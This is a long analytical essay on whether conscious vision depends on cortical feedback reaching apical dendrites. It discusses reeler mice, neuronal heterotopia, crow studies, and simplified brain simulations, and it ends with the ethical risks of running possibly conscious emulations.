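To distinguish the permissive view from the amplification view, experimenters would have to block the feedback and the coupling, separately and together, in animals that can tell a figure from its background. Mice are the practical choice. They could learn to report which side of a screen contained a patch of differently oriented lines, and the time they were willing to wait for a delayed reward would measure their confidence.

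The experimenters could remove feedback by silencing the axons that LM cells send into V1 while leaving LM active. They could remove coupling by blocking the receptors that connect the tuft to the cell body in V1's layer 5 cells. They would have to check each intervention directly. A pulse of light on the tuft should still increase the cell's firing when feedback is silenced, but should have no effect on firing when coupling is blocked. Signals from LM should still reach the tuft when coupling is blocked.

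The percentages of correct choices below are invented, but they show two results that would mean different things.

| LM feedback | Apical coupling | Feedback works only through the tuft | Feedback also works by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90 | 90 |
| Silenced | Present | 75 | 75 |
| Present | Blocked | 70 | 85 |
| Silenced | Blocked | 70 | 70 |

In the third column, silencing feedback makes no further difference once the coupling is blocked, so the feedback must act through the tuft. Blocking the coupling does slightly more harm than silencing LM because the tuft has other inputs. In the last column, silencing feedback does the same harm whether or not the coupling is blocked, so some feedback must reach the cell by another route, perhaps through LM fibres that contact basal dendrites.

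The experimenters could test whether another route would work as well as the tuft by leaving the coupling blocked and using light to replace the missing activity at the cell bodies. On some trials, they would add spikes whenever LM was active, regardless of the cell's input from the eyes. On others, they would add the same number of spikes, but in bursts and only when the cell had already responded to a line. If both methods restored performance and confidence equally well, any effective feedback would be enough for this task. If only the second did, the feedback would have to amplify the cell's existing response, and an emulation built from simple additive neurons would probably get figures and backgrounds wrong.

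If the second method worked, it would also show that other brain areas do not need the amplification to come from a dendrite. Someone could still insist that the mouse now chose correctly without seeing the figure. As with the unfolding argument, the mouse's behaviour could not show whether it saw the figure if V1's output were the same as before.

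## Whether a brain without ordinary layers can be conscious

Some brains grow with their cells in the wrong places or without a six-layered cortex, yet still guide behaviour well. They help distinguish the effects of where cells sit from the effects of how they connect. The clearest case is the reeler mouse, whose neurons mostly receive their usual inputs at unusual depths. Human malformations and bird brains are other cases. These cases make it unlikely that feedback must arrive at a particular depth, but they provide very little evidence about whether it must arrive in an apical compartment.

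### Scrambled layers in the reeler mouse

Reeler mice, named for their reeling walk, have a mutation that leaves them without reelin, a protein that guides new neurons into place as the cortex develops. Normally the deep layers form first, and younger neurons move past them towards the surface. For decades, anatomists thought the mutation simply reversed this order.

The real pattern is messier. Pielecka-Fortuna, Wagener and colleagues (2014), in *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional*, stained V1 for genes typically active in each layer. Layer 6-type cells were most common near the surface and layer 2/3-type cells in the lower half, but both appeared at every depth. Layer 4-type cells formed small clusters through most of the cortex.

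Signals from the eyes still seem to reach their usual target cells. The team made the endings of thalamic fibres glow green in mice whose layer 4-type cells glowed red, and the green endings gathered around the red clusters wherever these lay. This overlap does not prove that the fibres form synapses with the cells, but recordings in touch cortex show that thalamic fibres excite the layer 4-type cells directly, according to *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (Guy and Staiger, 2017). This input is weaker than normal, and the cortex appears to compensate through stronger excitation among its own cells, weaker inhibition, or both.

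### What reeler mice can see

V1 in reeler mice contains an orderly map of the visual scene. Pielecka-Fortuna's team compared seven mutants with eight normal littermates and found no significant difference in the quality or size of the map, or in the strength of the response. They measured changes in the light that active cortex reflects, a signal that averages over many cells. In older single-cell recordings, which Guy and Staiger review, many cells still preferred a particular orientation, but more cells than usual had no preference, and more had very broad receptive fields. Guy and Staiger point out that the experimenters may have sampled a different mix of cells, because depth no longer indicates a cell's type.

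In behavioural tests, reeler mice followed moving stripes with their heads as well as normal mice did, down to about the same stripe width. This reflex depends on circuits below the cortex, so it is weak evidence about V1. A better test is whether the reflex becomes sharper after one eye is kept closed for a week, because that improvement requires visual cortex. Acuity through the open eye rose by 20 per cent in reeler mice and 19 per cent in normal ones.

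The mice also learned to swim towards horizontal stripes, which marked a hidden platform, and away from vertical ones. Reeler mice took an average of 4.2 days to reach 90 per cent correct and normal mice took 3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups remembered the task two months later. The experimenters then reduced the angle between the two sets of stripes. Normal mice could tell them apart down to a difference of 11 degrees, but reeler mice needed 27. Only five normal and four reeler mice took this test, but the difference was statistically significant.

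Guy and Staiger conclude from such results that layers as such have no function in processing information, although they may save space or wiring. They suggest, for instance, that layers keep the paths between groups of cells similar in length. At a typical speed of 1.3 metres per second, an extra millimetre of axon delays a spike by 0.77 milliseconds. This is much shorter than the 20 to 30 milliseconds within which basal and apical input must coincide to produce a burst, but such delays could add up over a series of synapses.

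Their conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the orientation deficit could result from losing the layers. The deficit could also have other causes. Reeler mice have abnormal connections in the retina, and reelin still affects synapses in adults. Among other effects, it increases calcium currents through NMDA receptors, which Lamme thinks may help to sustain recurrence. So if reeler mice did turn out to lack some form of conscious vision, the scrambled layers would not necessarily be the cause.

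Guy and Staiger propose comparing reeler mice with mice that lose reelin only as adults, after their layers have formed. A deficit in both groups would suggest that the cause is the loss of reelin's function in the adult brain. But a deficit found only in reeler mice would not have to come from their abnormal layers, because reelin also shapes dendrites directly. *Reelin Functions, Mechanisms of Action and Signaling Pathways During Brain Development* explains that mice with one faulty copy of the reelin gene have abnormal dendrites even though their neurons are normally placed.

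### Feedback and apical dendrites in reeler mice

Reeler mice have feedback between cortical areas. *Afferent and efferent connections of the striate and extrastriate visual cortex* (1982) traced fibres between V1 and two neighbouring visual areas, 18a and 18b, and found connections in both directions between matching points of their maps. The pattern was indistinguishable from that of normal mice. The mutants therefore have the anatomical loops that RPT requires. But this kind of tracing does not show which part of a V1 cell the returning fibres contact, or whether they change its response.

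In *Repetitively burst-spiking neurons in reeler mice*, Staiger, Sachkova and colleagues (2022) examined the dendrites of large bursting cells in slices of touch cortex. These cells normally lie in the lower part of layer 5, but in the mutants most of them lay in the top third of the cortex. Their apical dendrites could point upwards, sideways, diagonally or straight down, and were harder to distinguish from the basal ones. Their total dendrite length was still close to normal, about 8.9 millimetres per cell compared with 9.5 in normal mice, although the team could reconstruct only five reeler cells.

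A cell whose apical dendrite points sideways cannot receive feedback in the usual way, on a tuft in layer 1. It could still receive feedback in a separate compartment if the feedback fibres followed the dendrite. Staiger and colleagues suggest that the dendrites turn towards fibres that take unusual routes, but they did not trace the inputs to these cells.

The cells burst almost exactly as normal ones do. Of nearly twenty electrical properties, only the gap between the first two spikes differed significantly, at 4.8 milliseconds instead of 5.5. But the experimenters injected current at the cell body, which can set off a burst without input from the tuft. To test apical amplification, they would have had to excite the tuft as well and see whether the cell fired more.

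The tuft may not work normally. According to *Reelin Functions, Mechanisms of Action and Signaling Pathways During Brain Development*, blocking part of the reelin pathway after development reduces the concentration of two ion channels, HCN1 and GIRK1, at the far end of apical dendrites. But *Distal Dendritic Enrichment of HCN1 Channels in Hippocampal CA1* reports that HCN1 kept its normal distribution in the hippocampus of mice that lost reelin as adults. Staiger and colleagues leave open whether the channels are normal in the reeler's layer 5-type cells. A supporter of apical amplification can therefore accept everything known about reeler mice and maintain that their feedback still works through separate compartments.

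### Neurons stranded below the cortex

Mice without the gene *Eml1* avoid the problem of missing reelin. Some of their cortical neurons reach a normal-looking position, while others stop too early and form a clump beneath the cortex, called a heterotopia. In *Emergence of neocortical function in heterotopic neurons*, Roig-Puiggros, Guyoton and colleagues (2024) found that these stranded neurons were also wrongly oriented but otherwise much like their counterparts above. They formed suitable long-distance connections and responded to sensory input.

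The team then used light to silence the cortex above the clump while the mice performed a sensory task, and the mice could still do it. The published version of the study, *Position-independent emergence of neocortical neuron molecular identity, connectivity and function* (2025), concludes that the misplaced neurons mainly drove discrimination. This is better evidence than preserved behaviour alone, because the experimenters ruled out the possibility that correctly placed cells were responsible for the performance. But a mouse can discriminate two stimuli without experiencing them, and the result does not show whether the clump needed feedback or where on its cells any feedback arrived.

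### Human malformations

Human cases could provide much better evidence of consciousness because people can describe what they see. Mutations in *EML1* cause heterotopia in people too. In the better-known band heterotopia, or double cortex syndrome, a sheet of misplaced neurons lies beneath the cortex. In lissencephaly, neuronal migration fails more widely, leaving a brain with few or no folds and a thick, abnormally layered cortex.

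Both conditions often involve epilepsy and intellectual disability, but their severity varies greatly. *Double cortex syndrome (subcortical band heterotopia)*, a case report, notes that some people with a band have a normal neurological examination. Such a person can be plainly conscious and see well. However, the cortex above the band may look normal on a scan, and perhaps that cortex supports the person's vision.

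Genetics makes this quite likely. Most people with the condition are women with one faulty copy of *DCX*, a gene on the X chromosome. Each of their cells uses only one of its two X chromosomes, so neurons using the working copy can migrate normally while others get stuck. *Double Cortex Syndrome*, another case report, links severity to the thickness of the band and to abnormalities of the cortex itself, which suggests that people do better when more ordinary tissue remains.

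Conversely, epilepsy can cause impairments that look like effects of the missing layers. *Subcortical Band Heterotopia Presented With Refractory Epilepsy and Reversible Aphasia* (Mahmud, 2021) describes a 22-year-old woman who had difficulty producing speech. Her speech recovered after doctors adjusted her drugs and controlled her seizures, although the band of misplaced neurons remained. The cortex above the band had unusually broad, flat folds, so it was probably not normal either. Her case suggests that a person can speak with a substantially malformed cortex, but her type of scan cannot show whether the areas she used for speech or vision had kept their layers.

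People with severe lissencephaly are much less likely to have spared tissue with ordinary layers, but they may be unable to speak or follow instructions, so there is less evidence of what they experience. Their disability is not evidence that they lack experience, because a person can see without being able to say so. The malformation also affects folding, connections and the spread of seizures, so the disability may not come from the abnormal layers alone.

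Mice with misplaced neurons often behave like their littermates, according to *Aberrant sorting of hippocampal complex pyramidal cells in type I lissencephaly*. Human cortex may depend more on its layers than mouse cortex does, or the tests given to mice may be too easy to reveal their deficits. The reeler mice's trouble distinguishing similar orientations suggests that easy tests are at least part of the explanation.

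### Crows that report a faint light

Birds have no six-layered cortex, but some make tools and plan for the future. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, looked for signs of consciousness in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region of the bird forebrain that functions much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. They trained two carrion crows to report whether a faint visual stimulus had appeared, and on some trials none had. After a short delay, a cue indicated how the crow should respond on that trial, so it could not prepare the movement in advance.

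The crows detected stimuli near the threshold about half the time, so the experimenters could compare trials with the same stimulus but different answers. They recorded from single neurons during the task. Early activity mostly followed the strength of the stimulus. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* reports that this response peaked at about 225 milliseconds and that activity from about 380 to 1,000 milliseconds distinguished the crow's answers. The later activity also appeared when a crow reported a stimulus that was not there.

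Nieder and colleagues regard this later activity as a marker of conscious perception. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, a critical review, objects that the crows made a perceptual decision rather than reporting an experience, and that neurons that predict a decision need not reflect what the animal feels. The objection seems right, and a later experiment using the same task strengthens it. One group of NCL neurons signalled that the stimulus was present, and another signalled that it was absent (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025, *Conscious birds*). The second group is easier to explain as part of a decision than as part of seeing something.

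When pigeons watch flashing lights that could be moving either horizontally or vertically, their reports switch back and forth although the display stays the same. People's conscious perception switches in a similar way. The pigeons' switching makes conscious vision in birds more plausible but doesn't establish it, because an unconscious system with two competing interpretations could also switch between them.

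RPT raises a further difficulty because NCL is not a visual area. Activity there would belong to Lamme's fourth stage, not to the local loops that he considers enough for seeing. Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that birds have feedforward and feedback connections in their visual system, but that nobody has interfered with these connections to test their contribution to awareness.

### Layers of a different kind

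In the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds’ brains for the first time*, Nieder concludes that conscious experience can arise "independently of the cerebral cortex". On this reading, layers are one way of organising a conscious brain, and birds have a different one. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 320 million years ago, so the two groups may have developed consciousness separately or inherited it from an animal without a six-layered cortex.

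The other reading is that birds have an equivalent circuit in a different arrangement. In the auditory forebrain, cells in region L2 receive input from the thalamus and express a gene typical of layer 4 in mammals. Cells in the arcopallium send signals to the brainstem and share a marker gene with layer 5. Sounds excite L2 first and other regions afterwards, much as activity spreads from layer 4 in a mammal. Guy and Staiger describe these similarities but conclude that layers are unnecessary, because the bird's cells sit in separate clusters.

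Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) weakened the contrast between bird and mammal brains. They used polarised light to measure the direction of nerve fibres in slices of bird brain, and tracers to follow local connections. Maldarelli and Güntürkün, the latter of whom took part in the study, report that fibres in the sensory areas run at right angles to one another in layers and columns, and that the same small circuit repeats across the tissue. NCL lacks this arrangement.

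Maldarelli and Güntürkün infer that layers may help to process sensory information, since a stack of sheets can analyse a map of the visual scene in several ways at once, and that consciousness can arise in NCL, which has no layers. The second inference depends on conscious perception happening in NCL. Under RPT, the important loops are in the sensory areas, where birds do have something like layers. If RPT is right, NCL therefore provides little evidence against the view that consciousness needs layers.

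The layers in a bird's forebrain differ from the six layers of mammalian cortex. Fibres run in similar directions in both, but that does not show that feedback in birds avoids the cells that receive sensory input. Most neurons in the bird forebrain also spread their dendrites in all directions and lack an apical dendrite, a long trunk that ends in a tuft. These neurons might still have electrically separate compartments. If they don't, and birds see consciously, then apical amplification is not the only way to make a percept conscious.

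### The argument from brains without layers

All these cases serve the same argument, in which X is some feature of ordinary cortical wiring:

1. This creature is conscious.
2. This creature lacks X.
3. Therefore, X is not necessary for consciousness in general.

The argument is valid because one exception refutes a claim of necessity. Whether it is sound depends on its premises, and the second premise changes with the meaning of X. X can be the depth of a feedback synapse, the type of cell or part of a cell it contacts, or its effect.

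| Case | Depth | Type of cell | Part of the cell | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeler mouse | Scrambled | Usual for thalamic input, unclear for feedback | Unknown | Normal maps, poorer discrimination of orientation |
| *Eml1* mouse | Below the cortex | Long-distance connections suitable | Unknown | Enough for a sensory task |
| Band heterotopia | Abnormal in the band, may be normal above it | Unknown | Unknown | Varies between people |
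| Bird sensory areas | Layers unlike the mammalian six | Partly similar | Probably no ordinary apical tuft | Not tested for awareness |
| Crow NCL | No layers | Unknown | Probably no ordinary apical tuft | Activity predicts the answer |

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that reeler mice see consciously and 99 per cent confident that their feedback arrives at abnormal depths. The probability that both are true is then between 89 and 90 per cent, so conscious vision very probably doesn't require feedback to arrive at the normal depths. If the same person is only 30 per cent confident that the feedback misses a separate apical compartment, the probability that the mice see consciously without such feedback is between 20 and 30 per cent. The mice are therefore only a weak counterexample to the claim that conscious vision requires feedback to a separate apical compartment.

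The first premise also needs care, because the creature's consciousness must depend on the brain area in question. A reeler mouse might consciously smell its food while its disordered V1 contributed nothing to experience, so an argument about V1 needs a mouse that consciously sees by means of V1. Someone who believes that layers are necessary can also reply that reeler mice must be unconscious because they lack them. Answering this without assuming the conclusion requires evidence other than the layers. That evidence is fairly good for reeler mice, because they have the same cell types, much the same long-distance connections and nearly the same visual behaviour as ordinary mice, which most people already believe can see. Crows differ from us in many more ways, so a doubter can propose more reasons why they might lack consciousness.

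### Preserving a human mind

Even if both premises are true, X may still be necessary for preserving a particular person. For example, reeler mice, even if they see consciously, probably cannot tell apart two sets of stripes whose angles differ by 15 degrees, which normal mice can do. If a person's emulation lost that ability, then even if it were conscious, the person would have reason to complain that it did not see as they did.

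These brains also had their whole development to adjust. The reeler's cortex appears to make up for weak thalamic input by changing the balance between excitation and inhibition, and its dendrites may grow towards misplaced fibres. A person's brain has adjusted to ordinary layers, so if an emulator moved feedback synapses in the finished copy to other cells or branches without adjusting anything else, the copy could work much worse than a reeler mouse's brain.

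Changing only the recorded depth of each cell would be different, because it would not affect a program that never uses depth. The reeler mouse is an imperfect natural version of this case. Its orientation deficit is a reason to check whether its connections stayed the same, but does not show that depth itself matters.

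## What is lost when a simulated cortex is simplified

Unlike reeler mice, which lose their layers but keep most of their connections, some well-known simulations keep the layers but reduce each cell to a point. Builders simplify mainly because detail takes more computing resources. For simulations of mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues give memory and the speed of communication between processors as the main hardware limits, and every extra compartment adds a voltage for the computer to store and update. Most such simulations combine data from many animals, so they don't emulate a particular brain, but they show which details builders give up first.

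### Layers without dendrites

In 2014, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the sensory cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface. Engineers have often used it to compare simulators. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* gives the model's size as 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The model leaves out layer 1 and divides its neurons into eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6.

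The layers determine which cells are likely to connect. Each pair of populations has its own connection probability, based mainly on data from cat V1 and rat touch cortex, according to *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs*. Within each pair, the program picks the sending and receiving cells at random. In one case the layer also affects strength, because excitatory synapses from layer 4 onto excitatory cells in layers 2/3 are twice as strong as other excitatory synapses.

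Once the program has made the connections, the layer labels do no more work. As *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* explains, each cell is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with a single compartment. Its voltage V follows the rule

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

where E is the resting voltage, R is the resistance of the membrane, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, and I is the sum of all the synaptic currents. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V resets. Currents from layer 2/3 and layer 6 both go into I, so the equation has no term for the place where a current enters the cell. If a real layer 5 cell has a dendrite that reaches the upper layers, this can survive in the model only as a higher chance of connections from cells there.

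The model has many loops between its own layers, but it combines feedback from other areas with input from neighbouring cortex and from below the cortex. It represents all of this as random spikes with a fixed average rate for each population, so it has no V2 whose signals depend on the scene.

*Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling* describes a later variant that divides the inhibitory cells into SOM, VIP and parvalbumin types. However, the cells they target are point neurons, which have no separate tuft for SOM cells to act on, so SOM cells cannot cancel the feedback while sparing the response to sensory input.

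### Passive dendrites in a model of mouse V1

Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020) at the Allen Institute built two versions of a model of mouse V1, one with branching cells and one with point neurons, which have no branches. According to the institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, sources of input and targets. Comparing the two therefore shows what the branches contribute when the wiring stays the same. The team found similar distributions of firing rates in both.

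The comparison left out both things that apical amplification needs, a tuft that can fire a calcium spike and feedback that could set one off, so it does not show that an emulator can drop the dendrites. The dendrites in the detailed version are passive, meaning they conduct current but cannot produce spikes of their own. Both versions received a steady random background in place of feedback from higher visual areas.

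In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* (2023), Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues added the feedback. The detailed version had about 52,000 branching cells surrounded by 179,000 point neurons, and they wanted it to respond to a bright flash as real mice do. Their recordings from mice showed when cells fired and where current flowed into and out of cells at each depth.

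Rimehaug and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses until its firing rates fell within the range found across mice. In most mice, current began flowing into cells in the upper layers about 60 milliseconds after the flash, but in the model this flow was still far too weak. They then took spikes recorded in the LM of real mice and delivered them to the model's V1, through synapses on the apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells, on both the tufts and the basal dendrites of layer 5 cells, and on inhibitory cells. After they adjusted the synaptic strengths further, the flow in the upper layers appeared and the whole pattern of currents fell within the normal range. When they switched off the feedback from LM at 60 milliseconds, the flow faded soon afterwards.

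The most important finding for anyone building an emulation is that the model's firing rates were already normal before it had any feedback from the higher visual area LM. An emulation could therefore pass a test of average firing rates while lacking the signals that make vision conscious according to recurrent processing theory (RPT). A full-field flash is also a weak test of what feedback contributes, because it contains no figure to separate from a background.

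The improved model still has no loop between areas. LM's spikes are a recording, so activity in the simulated V1 cannot change them. The feedback arrives at realistic places on the cells, but on the permissive view the model still lacks the exchange between V1 and LM.

### A whole cortex at rest

In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a much larger simulation, a model of the entire mouse cortex by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. GeekWire reports that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that the computer needs at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The detailed V1 model, with far fewer cells, needs about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores.

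The V1 model shows that a simulated neuron can have hundreds of compartments without having active dendrites. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on both models, told GeekWire that the whole-cortex simulation lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and very detailed sensory input. Without neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, the simulated cells cannot switch between the modes that Phillips and Marvan's group associate with waking, deep sleep and dreaming. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as resting, so the simulation does not test what feedback adds to seeing an object.

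A smaller model keeps more of the relevant detail. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits predicts in vivo cell-type-specific, behavioral state-dependent dynamics* describes a mouse motor cortex with just over 10,000 neurons, roughly a thousandth of the number in the Fugaku simulation. The model places synapses on the dendrites based on measurements, varies connections with depth at a finer scale than layers, and includes noradrenaline and inputs from seven other regions. It predicted how firing changed in real mice when experimenters blocked noradrenaline receptors or inactivated the thalamus. Simulations can therefore include this kind of detail, and leaving it out of a large one is partly a decision to use the computer's memory for more cells.

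### Discarding what a connectome records

Potjans and Diesmann used connection probabilities because nobody had mapped the individual synapses in the tissue they were modelling. Such a map now exists for one block of mouse visual cortex measuring 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres. The MICrONS project cut the block into nearly 28,000 slices about 40 nanometres thick and photographed almost all of them with electron microscopes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports a reconstruction with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

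The block includes parts of V1, LM and two other higher areas. The researchers chose the place where these areas meet to include cells that might exchange feedforward and feedback signals. Before removing the tissue, they recorded the activity of about 76,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films.

Every synapse in the reconstruction has a recorded position. Where the receiving cell's dendrites are complete, a modeller can trace the branch from the synapse to the cell body and determine whether the synapse is on the tuft or the basal dendrites. Converting these data into point neurons discards this measured information. That may be sensible, but the modeller needs a reason other than not knowing where the synapses are.

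For some feedback, though, the information is missing. The block leaves out the extremes of layer 1, where many feedback fibres meet apical tufts. Axons from areas outside the block enter it without their cell bodies, and people have corrected the automatic tracing for only some neurons. The published activity data also come from cell bodies, although Bae and colleagues made three of their fourteen scans sharp enough that someone might later extract signals from large apical dendrites. For now, the map shows where many feedback synapses lie but doesn't show how the tufts respond to their input.

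### Replacing a cell with a deep network

An engineer could also leave out the dendrites and use a substitute that preserves their effect on the cell's output. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated how complicated that substitute would have to be. They fed many patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond from the same input.

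An artificial neural network needed between five and eight layers to imitate the model cell well. These layers are successive steps of calculation, not cortical layers. When Beniaguev's team removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer between its input and output was enough.

NMDA receptors make such a difference because they respond to the local voltage, so synapses on the same branch can strengthen each other's effects. Suppose a branch with these receptors passes on the square of its total input. Two inputs of 2 then produce 16 if they share a branch, but 4 + 4 = 8 if they arrive on different branches. A branch without the receptors might pass on just the total, so the inputs would produce 4 wherever they arrive. The substitute for a cell with NMDA receptors therefore has to learn which synapses share a branch, while the substitute for the simpler cell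 can give each synapse a fixed weight.

The result supports keeping track of where synapses lie, but it is weaker evidence that the apical tuft in particular matters, since basal branches have NMDA receptors too. It also comes from a model cell rather than a living one. The number of layers measures how hard the cell is to imitate with one kind of network, and a program with two or three well-chosen compartments might imitate it nearly as well with much less calculation.

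A good substitute reproduces the timing of a cell's output spikes from its input spikes, at least for input similar to its training data. Like a point neuron, it has no tuft voltage for an experimenter to lower. It does not reproduce the electric field around the dendrites or the local changes that drive learning at synapses. It would not respond correctly to noradrenaline unless its training had included different noradrenaline levels. The networks in this study have no internal loops, so they also lose the exchange of spikes between the cell body and the apical zone.

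In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the substitute is only a simulation of the cell, because it produces the right output by a different internal rule. But a model built from a million such substitutes could still emulate the brain at the level of whole cells, since each spike would have the same causes and effects among cells as in the original brain. Whether this is enough depends on the level at which consciousness arises, on which the three views disagree.

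Mitelut would allow far coarser substitutes. His emulators can be trained on the activity of whole parcels of brain tissue, even as recorded by fMRI, though he expects finer recordings to make them more accurate. A model at that scale might predict what a person says about a picture without simulating any V1 cells that could receive feedback.

### Five versions of the same tissue

Suppose an engineer scans a block of tissue containing connected parts of V1 and V2, and builds five programs from the data. The full-dendrite version has active branches and puts every synapse where the scan found it. The two-compartment version gives each pyramidal cell an apical and a somatic part and assigns each synapse to one of them, but doesn't store the synapses' depths. The gain version uses point neurons, and V2's feedback multiplies a V1 cell's response to its other input. The additive version uses the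 same point neurons but adds the feedback to that input. In the last version, the engineer cuts the connections from V2 to V1.

The table shows whether each program, running on an ordinary computer, would keep the features of feedback that each view requires. A "yes" does not mean the program would be conscious, because each view also has other conditions for consciousness.

| Version | Any effective feedback | Amplification through apical dendrites | Physical wiring |
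|---|---|---|---|
| Full dendrites | Yes: V2 affects V1 as it did in the brain | Yes, if the tufts are coupled to the cell bodies at the right strength | Disputed: the computer has no such wiring, but a close approximation might count |
| Two compartments | Yes, if V1's responses match the original | Yes: feedback arrives separately and amplifies | No: the compartments are only stored numbers |
| Gain | Yes, if V1's responses match the original | Disputed: feedback amplifies, but without a separate compartment | No: the computer has no such wiring |
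| Additive | Disputed: feedback has an effect, but not the original one | No: feedback can make a cell fire by itself | No: the computer has no such wiring |
| No feedback | Disputed: V2 cannot affect V1, but V1 still has internal loops | No: V2 has nothing to amplify with | No: even the simulated connection is gone |

The dispute over the gain version is partly about words. In the two-compartment version, the apical voltage *a* might fade by a tenth at each step and rise with new feedback *f*, so that *a*(t+1) = 0.9*a*(t) + *f*(t). If the gain version calculates its multiplier by the same rule, and both programs use the result in the same way, they do the same arithmetic under different names. It would then be odd to claim that only one of them keeps what consciousness requires.

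A real apical compartment does more than apply a gain. It has its own threshold for calcium spikes, receives separate inhibition from SOM cells, and responds to spikes that travel back from the cell body. An engineer could add these features to the gain version, but adding all of them would make it a two-compartment model. Proponents of the view that feedback must amplify through apical dendrites therefore need to specify which features matter. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether a bare multiplier meets their requirement.

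Supporters of the permissive view disagree about the additive version, depending on what they hope to preserve. Weak additive feedback can still make V1 respond more to a figure than to its background, which might be enough for some organised vision. But it does not preserve a particular person's vision, because the simulated cells respond to faint or absent lines differently from that person's own cells.

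In the version without feedback, the loops inside V1 might still qualify, because Lamme counts horizontal connections within an area as part of recurrence. Kozuch requires a loop that includes a mid-level area, which V1's internal loops lack. This disagreement matters to researchers who might hope to avoid creating experiences by leaving out feedback from higher areas.

In the column for physical wiring, only the answer for the full-dendrite version is uncertain, because Seth leaves open whether a digital approximation of biological computation could be good enough. Someone who thinks consciousness strictly requires real connections would answer "no" in all five rows.

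### Moving the feedback synapses

The full-dendrite version would allow a test that is impossible in a living animal. An engineer could move every feedback synapse from the tufts of V1's layer 5 cells to their basal dendrites without changing the sending cells, receiving cells, number of synapses, delays or total strength. V2 would have to keep responding to V1 so that any change could travel around the loop. The engineer would then show the same images to the original and altered simulations.

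"Total strength" can mean either the synapses' total conductance (how much current they let through at a given voltage) or their total effect on the voltage at the cell body. Suppose a synapse raises that voltage by 0.1 millivolts when it is on the tuft and by 0.5 when it is on a basal dendrite. Moving it from the tuft to the basal dendrite would make its effect five times as large, and V1 might change for that reason alone. The engineer should therefore run the test twice, once with the moved synapses' conductance unchanged and once with it cut to a fifth. A difference that appears only in the first run is an effect of strength, while one that remains in the second is better evidence that the compartment matters.

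As a further control, the engineer could shuffle the synapses among branches of the same tuft. If V1 changes just as much, the exact branch a synapse is on may matter more than whether the dendrite is apical or basal.

Rimehaug and colleagues did something similar with other synapses. They moved the thalamic and local excitatory synapses on layer 4 cells, which had been on both apical and basal dendrites, onto the basal dendrites alone. This roughly doubled the currents these cells contributed but left their firing rates essentially unchanged. Moving the synapses onto the apical dendrites lowered the rates somewhat and changed the currents even more. They found a similar pattern in layers 2/3 and 5, though they caution that currents and firing rates do not always change this independently.

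A model with passive dendrites cannot show whether feedback synapses can be moved as safely. In such a model, moving a synapse mainly changes how much of its current reaches the cell body and when. It cannot prevent a calcium spike, because the model has none. Testing that effect would require the full-dendrite version, which would first have to reproduce the bursts that Larkum's group found in brain slices.

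Average firing rates would be a poor basis for comparison, since the V1 model got them right without any feedback. These measurements would be more revealing:

| Measurement | Expected change if apical targeting matters |
|---|---|
| V1 firing when V2 is active but no image is present | Rises |
| Bursts when a line and feedback arrive together | Become rarer |
| Difference between responses to figure and background | Shrinks or becomes less reliable |
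| V1 firing after an image disappears | Lasts longer |
| Effect of SOM cells | No longer cancels feedback |
| Current flowing into cells in the upper layers | Weakens, even if firing stays the same |

The last measurement also shows whether the move worked as intended. For the others, the engineer should use images that require grouping, including faint and ambiguous ones, and measure responses in V2 as well as V1.

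If these measurements barely changed, and the model's dendrites behaved like real ones, there would be little functional reason to keep feedback in a separate compartment. If the measurements did change, the engineer would next adjust the strengths of the moved synapses and test the model on new images. If this corrected the change, apical targeting would be just one way to get the right responses. If the change remained, it would mean that feedback through the basal dendrites cannot produce those responses, at least in this model.

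Neither result would settle whether the move removed consciousness. Suppose the emulated person says after the move that pictures look flat and figures no longer stand out. A supporter of the permissive view would say that the feedback had lost its proper effect, and a supporter of apical amplification would say that V1 had lost its amplifier. Someone who thinks consciousness requires physical wiring would say that no one was seeing the pictures before the move either. If the emulated person reported no difference, the report would have the same causes outside V1 as before, and all three could keep their views.

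### The costs of a wrong verdict

People will have to decide how to treat simplified emulations before anyone settles this question. Zanichelli and colleagues list rapidly testing neurological and psychiatric treatments among the reasons to build brain emulations, and the team behind the Fugaku simulation hopes eventually to study Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. A good model of a disorder might reproduce any distress the disorder causes. If researchers wrongly decide that their emulation is unconscious, they could cause that distress every time they run it.

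Even a small chance that an emulation is conscious matters when researchers run it many times. If the chance is 1 per cent and they put it through 10,000 painful episodes, the expected number of conscious episodes is 100. Because the same program produces every episode, either all of them would be conscious or none would, so a mistake could involve all 10,000. The researchers might switch to the gain version because it has no apical compartments, but that would reduce the risk only to the extent that apical amplification is the right theory. On the permissive view, it might not reduce the risk at all.

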